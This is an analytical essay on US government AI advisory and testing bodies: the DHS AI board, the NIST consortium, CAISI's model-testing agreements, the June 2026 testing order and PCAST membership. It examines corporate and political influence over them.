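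Every member also had to serve as a representative, so the criminal conflict-of-interest statute did not apply to those from outside the federal government. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and one of its largest shareholders, could discuss anything on the agenda without a waiver or a disclosure form. The label accurately described a chief executive, but it was an odd fit for Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, who was a full-time federal official and so remained bound by the statute. Mayorkas could have appointed the outsiders as special government employees and granted waivers where necessary, which would have created documents the public could request.

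The members of the National Security Commission on AI had filed disclosure forms, and a court eventually ordered the commission to follow FACA's rules on meetings and records. Neither safeguard applied to Mayorkas's board. Outsiders could still file freedom-of-information requests for the department's own records, but the department could withhold confidential business information.

### Whom Mayorkas chose

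Mayorkas told reporters that he had been personally involved in choosing the members, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* (2024). In its announcement, reprinted in full in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), the department said that he selected them. The *Federal Register* notice expressly did not invite applications.

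At a briefing described in Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had looked for leaders who together would represent "each integral part of the ecosystem" for AI in infrastructure. At the launch, he called it "very important" to include the main developers of AI (Shepardson, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*, Reuters). Asked about criticism of OpenAI's Sam Altman, he said he had felt "no hesitation" about appointing Altman.

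Mayorkas left out social media companies because he considered theirs "a discrete line of endeavor" that was not central to the board's work. FedScoop notes that social media is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. This reasonably explains the absence of X, but it fits Meta less well, because Meta owns Facebook but also develops Llama, a widely used family of AI models. The board did include Adobe, which is best known for design software.

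The table sorts the original 22 members by their main affiliation.

| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) | 8 |
| Other technology companies | Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Chuck Robbins (Cisco) | 2 |
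| Companies outside the technology industry | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) | 3 |
| Civil rights and policy groups | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy and Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) | 5 |
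| Academics | Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | 1 |
| Public officials | Bruce Harrell (mayor of Seattle), Wes Moore (governor of Maryland), Arati Prabhakar (White House) | 3 |

AI vendors, strictly defined, held eight seats, or 36%. Including Adobe, which builds AI into its software, and Cisco, which sells networking equipment, raises the count to ten, or 45%. Companies of all kinds held 13 seats, or 59%, so SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board* is right that "Corporate executives dominate". AI vendors alone fell short of a majority even on the looser count, but their strict share was higher than on the national security commission (33%) or the first NAIAC roster (22%).

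All 13 company members were chief executives, whereas the AI vendors on NAIAC had sent people below that rank. This made some sense for a board meant to encourage voluntary action, since a chief executive can make a promise on the company's behalf and then see that it is carried out.

Infrastructure operators had far fewer seats than technology vendors. Delta, Occidental and Northrop Grumman were the only companies from outside the technology industry, and the original roster had no electric or water utility, bank, hospital, telephone company or union. Mayorkas could have filled any of these gaps without removing a vendor, because 13 of the 35 permitted seats were empty.

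### The objections, and open source in particular

Critics reacted within days. *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who wrote, "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement." It also reports Mayorkas's reply that he was unconcerned about the number of technology executives because they understood that the board's mission was not "about business development". This reply addresses motives, but most worries about conflicts of interest don't depend on bad motives. An executive who isn't thinking about sales during a meeting can still see the risks much as his or her company sees them.

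Goldman also made a practical argument for including the vendors: a board on deploying AI in infrastructure needs to hear from the companies that will deploy it. They know how their models fail and what customers are asking to do with them. I mostly agree that this justifies including OpenAI or Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why the board needed nearly three times as many AI vendors as operators from other industries.

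The most specific objection was that the board left out open-source AI companies, which release models that anyone can download, modify and run, sometimes with licence restrictions. Developers of closed models sell access to models they keep on their own computers. Goldman lists Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, Hugging Face and Databricks among the missing companies, and quotes Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying "We were snubbed". Some members' companies, including Google, had also released open models, but they earned far more from closed ones.

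Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, explained in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that companies with closed models have an incentive to advise against open ones for "safety reasons", because an infrastructure operator that takes the advice becomes a likelier customer. Some safety concerns about open models are genuine, since a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. This makes the conflict harder to police, because self-interested advice would sound the same as sincere advice. Thacker still expected the board to improve information sharing between the government, operators and AI companies.

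In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) presented the board as an example of large technology companies feeding national security agencies "an anti-open-source message". The firm invests in AI start-ups that compete with those companies, so it had its own commercial interest in the argument.

The department had practical reasons to hear from open-source developers. In 2024, its investigators tested an open-source model for summarising law enforcement reports and found that such models gave them useful flexibility, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils 'practical' AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*.

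Official descriptions of the board's scope also differed. Biden's order called for it to advise the Secretary and the infrastructure community, the *Federal Register* notice limited its duties to advising the Secretary, and the launch announcement added other companies and "the broader public". The board had no power to rule on whether AI models were safe, though its name suggested that it did.

### The November 2024 framework

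The board first met in May 2024. Members identified problems including the lack of a common approach to deploying AI, flaws in physical security and a reluctance to share information within industries (Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*). Mayorkas said afterwards that members had described civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety" (GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*). The five members from civil rights and policy groups probably influenced that view.

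On November 14, 2024, the Department of Homeland Security published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. It covers attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install those systems. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the department and the board ranked the possible harms on four levels. The lowest is disruption at a single facility that affects local people, and the highest includes significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

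The framework has separate recommendations for five groups, all of them voluntary.

- Cloud and compute providers should vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres and watch for anomalous activity. They should also give customers a clear way to report anything suspicious.
- AI developers should build in security from the start, check whether models have dangerous capabilities and test them for bias and failures. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the dangerous capabilities include autonomous activity and skills in cybersecurity and the life sciences.
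- Infrastructure operators should keep people involved in consequential decisions, protect customer data, train their staff and tell the public how they use AI. They should also share results with developers, who otherwise may not learn how a model behaves in a power station or an airport.
- Civil society, which here includes universities, should help to write standards, carry out research and educate policymakers and the public.
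- Government bodies should fund research, use AI responsibly themselves and advance good practice, including through laws and regulations.

Industry had a large part in writing these recommendations. The department's announcement, carried in Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), described the framework as "developed by and for" organisations at each layer of the AI supply chain, along with civil society and public bodies. Mayorkas told reporters that industry had been "intensely engaged" and had helped to make the guidelines practical. Because the board was exempt from FACA, outsiders had no right under that law to see the drafts and could not easily find out which members had asked for which wording.

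### Did the framework ask less of the vendors?

If vendors had used their seats to protect themselves, one might expect the framework to give them fewer responsibilities than other groups. Baker McKenzie's summary allows a rough count of each group's responsibilities.

| Group | Recommendations | Seats on the original board |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and compute providers | 10 | 10 seats shared with AI developers, including Adobe and Cisco |
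| AI developers | 15 | Included in the 10 above |
| Infrastructure operators | 16 | 3 |
| Civil society, including universities | 6 | 6 |
| Public sector | 8 | 3 |

By this measure, the vendors were not treated leniently. Developers have almost as many recommendations as operators, and a company like Microsoft, which rents out computing power and also develops models, has 25. But the count gives locking a data centre the same weight as submitting to an independent assessment, so how burdensome each recommendation would be also matters.

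The framework is least demanding for cloud providers, because customers such as banks already expect them to vet suppliers, control access and keep data available. It is more demanding for developers, but with some qualifications. Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, notes that developers should identify AI-generated content where this is technically feasible and "commercially reasonable", and should support independent assessments for models that present heightened risks. Part of the framework repeated promises that several of the companies had made to the White House in 2023 to test their models and develop ways to label AI-generated content.

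Operators have a longer and more open-ended job. They have to supervise the AI, retrain staff, test systems periodically and keep backups for when the AI fails. Much of this would fall to them under any sensible scheme, because they run the equipment. But they cannot assess a model properly unless its developer tells them enough about it. The framework asks developers to help customers assess risks themselves, which is useful to operators but leaves them with much of the work.

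The resulting framework offers little support for the open-source objection. None of the three law firms' summaries mentions advice to avoid open models. The closest item in Baker McKenzie's summary is that developers should take a "risk-based approach" to managing access to their models, which could be awkward for a company that lets anyone download them. Thacker's worry about incentives was reasonable, but these summaries show no sign that closed-model companies used the framework to shut out rivals.

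Vendors gained most from the document being voluntary. Mayorkas said that wide adoption might help to delay or prevent premature regulation, which could "impair our leadership in the world and suffocate our inventiveness". By contrast, the European Union's AI Act puts strict obligations on high-risk AI systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, before companies can sell them, as Morrison Foerster explains. American vendors would generally prefer Mayorkas's approach, but that doesn't show that they persuaded him to take it, because the board had no power to write binding rules and he may well have held this view before he appointed anyone.

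All 23 people then on the board supported the framework, according to Mayorkas. The chief executive of IBM and Marc Benioff of Salesforce praised it (Kirkland (2024), in *DHS Issues AI Framework to Secure Critical Infrastructure*). The support of the civil rights members counts against the idea that industry wrote its own rules, though a non-binding document is easier to agree on. Mayorkas expected members to adopt the guidelines in their own organisations and persuade others to follow. The best test of the case for having chief executives on the board would be whether they did so, but the law firms' summaries describe no deadline and no procedure for checking.

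### Dismissal and termination

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. After that, nothing required the department to have an AI board. On the same day, the acting Secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) names the AI board as one of those committees. The board's members had served about nine months of their two-year terms.

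The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that Huffman's memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and prioritizing national security. A spokesperson added that the department would not tolerate committees that tried to undermine the President's agenda. Neither explanation concerned AI or the companies on the board, so the dismissals cannot be read as a response to critics of industry influence.

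Most of the public argument was about another committee, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its members while investigating Chinese-linked attacks on American telecommunications companies. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said the department's new leaders should be free to decide that board's future. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a blog post by someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's committees, predicted that the replacements would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. Mayorkas's AI board had been vulnerable to a milder version of this problem because its members also owed their seats to the official they were advising.

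Huffman had invited the dismissed members to reapply, but the Department of Homeland Security formally ended the AI board on March 7, 2025, before that could matter. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended seven other bodies and named no successor. Baker McKenzie had expected the framework to outlast the board because industry had done so much to shape it. Companies could still follow it, but they no longer had a board to discuss it with or a Secretary who had said he expected them to adopt it.

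The department did refill its general advisory council in June 2025. HSToday's *President Trump Announces Appointments to the Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025) lists Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, among the members. His firm had attacked the AI board as serving Big Tech. The council covers homeland security as a whole, so it is not a direct replacement for the AI board.

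In June 2026, Trump signed an order that took up some of the AI board's subject matter again. It set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and expanded state and local authorities' access to AI-enabled defensive tools. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for how developers deal with the government before releasing their most advanced models.

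## NIST's AI consortium and its model-testing centre

The Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024, two months before Alejandro Mayorkas announced his 22 hand-picked advisers. The department's standards agency, NIST, had invited any organisation with relevant technical skills to apply. The consortium began with more than 200 members and grew to more than 280.

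NIST also houses the government's small centre for testing AI models. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The consortium develops ways of measuring AI systems, while the centre evaluates particular models, often before their developers release them. Neither can make a company take part.

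### How an organisation joins

An organisation applies to join the consortium with a letter of interest describing the role it wants, the expertise it would bring, and the products, data or other capabilities it would use. NIST estimates that the form takes about five minutes. It accepts complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and expects to review new applicants about twice a year. Successful applicants sign a CRADA, a contract for joint research with a federal laboratory. They can contribute technical expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for workshops.

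The contract requires more than the letter does. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, it must name everyone who contributes, including people who help only informally or never deal with NIST directly. An organisation's new team members cannot start until NIST has completed an amendment naming them. NIST also screens every applicant first. Individuals cannot join, but foreign organisations can, and the first members included Citadel AI, a Japanese start-up.

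Organisations originally had 75 days to apply, until January 15, 2024. More than 600 sent letters, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, which suggests that roughly half eventually got in. The 2026 rules have no deadline.

### Does an open door produce balance?

The first membership list, from NIST (2024), has 224 organisations, not counting one duplicate. The table sorts them by type, though some classifications are debatable, such as counting hospitals as nonprofits.

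| Type of member, February 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing | 15 | 7% |
| Other companies | 102 | 46% |
| Trade associations and similar industry bodies | 11 | 5% |
| Nonprofits, research institutes and professional societies | 54 | 24% |
| Universities | 38 | 17% |
| Government bodies | 3 | 1% |
| Union bodies | 1 | Under 1% |

Adding borderline vendors such as Apple, Databricks and Hugging Face would bring the first row to about 20, still under a tenth of the membership, whereas vendors held 36% of the seats on Mayorkas's board. Meta, Databricks and Hugging Face, which were not on that board, joined the consortium. So did EPIC, the privacy group that had sued the National Security Commission on AI. By headcount, open entry produced a much more varied group than selection by officials did.

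Headcount is a poor guide to influence in the consortium because its output depends on who does the work. A large AI company already employs people to evaluate models, can send some of them to every working group, and has a commercial reason to do so. In NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives*, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, describes membership as one of the ways the company hopes to "help inform international standards in the interest of our customers". Some companies also have ties to other members. Microsoft owns GitHub, a separate member, and helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also joined.

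Some small organisations are at less of a disadvantage than others. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits on the list, mainly test advanced models, so their work in the consortium is close to their own research. Their testers could easily matter more to a working group than the staff of a large bank. The time is harder to justify for a group like the National Fair Housing Alliance, which knows a lot about discrimination but has many other things to do. I therefore expect open entry to favour technical specialists as well as large companies, and to leave out people who know mainly about AI's effects.

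That is hard to check without knowing who attended or wrote what. NIST promised in its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), that the work would be "open and transparent". It publicised the consortium's first in-person meeting, in December 2024. But in May 2026 FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST now promises the complete list of activities and their outcomes to members only.

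Members also have little freedom to describe the work. The 2026 contract gives them a fixed statement about their participation, and NIST warns that it will act if they go beyond it. They may repost NIST's announcements. A member planning an opinion article must send NIST the draft for clearance, although the guidance is unclear on whether this covers articles on subjects other than the consortium. A vendor can accept these rules fairly easily, because it has lobbyists and direct contact with officials. An advocacy group gives up more by joining, because much of its influence comes from public criticism.

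The Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on balanced membership, meetings and records would address some of these problems, but NIST set up the consortium under the law on research agreements instead. That is a reasonable choice for joint technical work.

### From AI safety to AI adoption

NIST launched the original consortium to support President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, with work on testing, risk management and labelling AI-generated content. Its founding tasks included developing guidance on spotting potentially harmful capabilities and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

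On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader scope that emphasised measurement, innovation and adoption. Promoting American AI technology became one of its aims. By October 2026, the list of expertise that NIST wants from members no longer included AI safety, trustworthy or responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming or the study of how people and AI work together. NIST had added security vulnerabilities to the list. It had also replaced "AI" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the whole technology.

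The work changed less than the vocabulary. NIST announced six task groups:

- The testing standards group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST will submit to the private organisations that develop them.
- The risk annotation group is building tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- The evaluation methods group looks for gaps and unanswered questions in the science of testing AI.
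- The group on bias and the limits of generative AI works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.
- The documentation group produces templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, shares ways of testing for risks in those fields.

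Three of these groups deal directly with risk, so safety research has continued under other names. Vendors probably have the most to gain from the testing standards group. A company whose preferred test appears in a zero draft may avoid redesigning its procedures later, while others have to argue against existing text. They can still seek changes, because a zero draft is only the start of the standards process.

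Members may not be able to take part in all of the consortium's work. NIST can choose the participants in any national security research it organises at its sole discretion and impose extra security requirements, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026). The organisations with the closest ties to government may well be the ones chosen for these smaller groups.

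NIST (2026) cited the National AI Initiative Act, Trump's January 2025 order on AI and his July 2025 AI Action Plan as grounds for the consortium's new direction. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the Action Plan. NIST's press release mentions no vote by the members. Members did not have to reapply. The release required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes, but the formal notice provided only that NIST "may" ask them to. NIST later sent draft amendments to all original members with active contracts.

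The consortium's renaming is better evidence of political control than of industry control. A focus on adoption suits companies that sell AI, but it was also the policy of an elected president, and NIST does not attribute it to lobbying by members.

### What CAISI's agreements cover

CAISI has a harder problem than the consortium because it needs access to a company's most valuable product to look for faults in it. It gets that access through agreements. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The centre later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

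In May 2026 CAISI, NIST's model-testing centre, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the developers with which it has testing agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let government evaluators test models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse a request. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a national security task force that CAISI convenes.

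By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies had not released. Under these agreements, the government learns about a model early, and the company gets free advice from people who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that the company cannot. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not include every leading developer.

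The centre's purpose had also changed. The Commerce Department under Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre. Two involve securing AI and protecting it from adversaries, and one involves tracking competition with China. The other two are helping AI spread through the American economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American systems.

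Testing AI models and promoting American AI can support each other, since customers are more likely to buy a product that a credible tester has examined. The two aims conflict when a test finds a serious flaw in an American model, because an official responsible for promoting American AI has a reason to keep quiet about it, even if no company asks them to.

### Testing before release under the June 2026 order

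Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another route for testing models before release, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) has a larger role than NIST. The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days (Federal Register, 2026).

The NSA's director first decides which models belong in the scheme as "covered frontier models", using classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities that agencies develop. The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.

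If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, are meant to use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. The order requires protections for confidential information and intellectual property but does not require the government to publish results.

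NIST has a modest role in this process. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for designing the framework, and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order does not name CAISI, although Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) confirms that the centre has a role in testing models under the framework.

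Trump had called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version of the order on May 21 because he worried that it would slow American companies down. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the final text was almost identical to a leaked draft, except that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. A short review delays developers less but leaves less time to discover an unfamiliar risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies may decline to take part and that officials may define covered models too narrowly.

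Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. De Mooy criticised its secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that it was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. An American company that sells access to a closed model could therefore face a review that a Chinese competitor avoids.

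### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

The order explicitly states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The dispute is over the government's actions after Trump signed it. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI could plan a broad release after the administration gave its approval in July.

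*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. OpenAI delayed its model without a legal order because it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to a president controlling releases under secret rules, because he could use that power to reward friends or punish critics. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

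People with different politics share some of this concern. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but feared that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it dislikes. The LessWrong post describes the order as preparation for licensing and also criticizes it because most staff at AI companies lack the security clearance to learn how the system works.

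On the day Trump signed the order, the White House replied that developers would share cyber models voluntarily and that it was not overseeing all new models. It considered such oversight harmful to free speech and innovation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order. Their praise is weak evidence that they felt free to refuse, since a company worried about retaliation would also have good reason to praise it.

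The legal position favours the White House. Just Security argues that an order could not have created a permit system without statutory authority and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. This may also explain why the pressure came through export-control law instead. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that export controls were never designed for this purpose and that the department acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds for danger. The immediate cause was apparently an Amazon report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon had competing interests, because it sells its own AI models and is a major investor in Anthropic.

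Anthropic had to withdraw models after releasing them, which looks more like a product recall than a licence, whereas OpenAI held back a broad release until officials approved it, which is close to licensing. Both cases came before the framework was finished, so they show what the government can do to a developer but not what it demands of every participant. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form", which seems about right. Whether it is voluntary in practice would be tested if a leading company declined the review and released its model anyway. Few companies will want to try this, especially as Anthropic had already been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years when the department acted against it.

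### The move toward the White House

CAISI had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April, the administration hired one and fired them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting director.

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official.

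An Associated Press investigation by Garance Burke followed on November 8. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress had begun asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped.

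The informality is itself a problem, because outsiders can more easily see who is responsible for an office when a department transfers it formally. If staff officially belong to Commerce but take instructions from the White House, it is harder for Congress to know whom to question about a missing report.

A White House official told The Information that the move was meant to improve coordination, as difficulties working with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. This is plausible, since the June order divides testing among several agencies and gives some of the main decisions to the NSA. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

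The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement instead mentioned the President's new AI task force and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science council. Neither explains why the centre stopped publishing, though both might be useful.

### Pressure from companies and pressure from politicians

Companies can threaten the centre's independence by limiting what it learns. Its evaluators rely on them for models, technical details and versions without safeguards, and a small budget makes it harder to manage without their help. A company unhappy with a critical report could answer questions more slowly or decline to renew its agreement, and evaluators who expect this may soften their findings.

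The centre's political superiors can limit what it does with its findings by replacing its director, choosing its priorities or keeping a report from the public. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or play down results in deference to the tech industry, in which case political and industry pressure would work together. But a president could also exaggerate a risk to hurt a company he dislikes, and the dispute with Anthropic gives that worry some basis.

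The evidence for political control is currently stronger than the evidence for control by companies. The administration has changed the centre's name twice, fired a director within days and brought its staff closer to the White House. There is no public record of a company withholding a model to punish the centre, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want better testing, but it could equally prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter rules from someone else.

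None of this proves that anyone has changed a test result. Reports may have stopped because more of the work is classified, because companies insisted on confidentiality or because officials feared embarrassment. Each explanation would call for a different response. Outsiders cannot tell which is correct while the agreements, the framework and the results are not public.

A law requiring companies to provide access would reduce the centre's dependence on them. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment. But by itself, such a law could make political control more dangerous, because the people directing the centre would gain power over companies that currently have at least a formal right to refuse. The Center for American Progress would pair new powers to restrict a model with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts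 and possibly a congressional override. A duty to publish test results, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets, would help against both corporate and political pressure. It would also give other researchers a chance to find mistakes that neither pressure caused.

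## The President's science council of 2026

The science council that the White House mentioned in its reply to the Associated Press is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Its unpaid advisers, mostly from outside government, recommend science and technology policy to the President. President Trump appointed its first 13 outside members on March 25, 2026. Six come from companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing, and one works at a university. In October, Trump's AI task force asked the council to assess the risks of AI.

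### How the President fills the seats

Trump re-established the council three days after returning to office. Executive Order 14177 (Federal Register, 2025) allows up to 24 members, including the President's science adviser and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, who co-chair the council. The President appoints the rest, who must be "distinguished individuals and representatives" from outside the federal government with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The order sets no quota for scientists and no cap on company representatives, and it doesn't require the President to invite nominations.

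The order assigns duties "insofar as" FACA "may apply", leaving open whether it does. The Act almost certainly applies, because the President set up the council to get advice and most of its members have their main jobs outside the federal government. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) cited FACA as the reason for announcing an open meeting of an earlier council.

Trump's order gives most of the President's duties under FACA to the Secretary of Energy, whose department also funds and staffs the council. This is awkward because both the secretary and the department have ties to council members' companies. According to the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright used to sit on the board of the nuclear company Oklo, whose chief executive is now a council member. The department is also buying supercomputers from Nvidia,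 Dell and Oracle, which all have people on the council.

The council had no outside members for its first 14 months. In February 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter published by Rep. Foushee's office (2026) that there was no recent public record of the council's members or activities. Trump announced the 13 appointments five weeks later.

### Who the members are

The table groups the members by main affiliation, using the job descriptions in Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, and the Revolving Door Project's account of their businesses.

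| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell AI models, AI chips or cloud computing | Sergey Brin (Google), Safra Catz (Oracle), Larry Ellison (Oracle), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | 6 |
| Other technology companies | Michael Dell (Dell Technologies) | 1 |
| Investors | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm), David Friedberg (The Production Board) | 3 |
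| Nuclear energy companies | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | 2 |
| Universities | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 1 |
| Co-chairs | Michael Kratsios (White House science adviser), David Sacks (Craft Ventures) | 2 |

Vendor members hold six of the 13 outside seats, or 46%. Adding the co-chairs to the total lowers the share to 40%, still higher than on the Homeland Security board (36%) or the National Security Commission on AI (33%). Dell and Andreessen are borderline cases. Dell's company had more than $43 billion of AI servers on order, according to the trade publication R&D World, and Andreessen's firm owns part of OpenAI. Counting both as vendors raises their share of the outside seats to 62%.

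R&D World argues that all 13 members have a financial stake in AI. This is loosely true, but their interests are very different. Oklo hopes to power data centres, so it benefits if AI uses a lot of electricity, regardless of who builds the models or what tests they have to pass. Google and Meta have much more to lose from a rule about the models themselves.

Nobody on the council works for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted in particular that Trump had left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But at least four members have a reason to care how OpenAI does, because of Andreessen's stake in it, Oracle's deal to supply it with computing worth more than $300 billion over five years, and Altman's backing of Oklo.

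The roster could still change. In *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors*, the White House promised more members "in the near future". There has been no public sign of them since, and a White House web page dated late October, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), still referred to Trump's "first members". Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, said after the announcement that Trump could add as many as 11 people. But the order counts the co-chairs among the 24, so the limit appears to be nine. If all nine were academics, the vendor share would fall to 25% and academics would hold 42% of the seats.

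### What changed from earlier councils

President Biden's council had 30 members. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, reports that 20 of them belonged to the National Academies, which elect the country's leading scientists, engineers and doctors. At least three of the 13 members of Trump's council belong to the Academies. The National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the engineering academy.

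All three academy members are also vendor members. Academy membership is a reasonable sign of technical achievement but weak evidence of financial independence.

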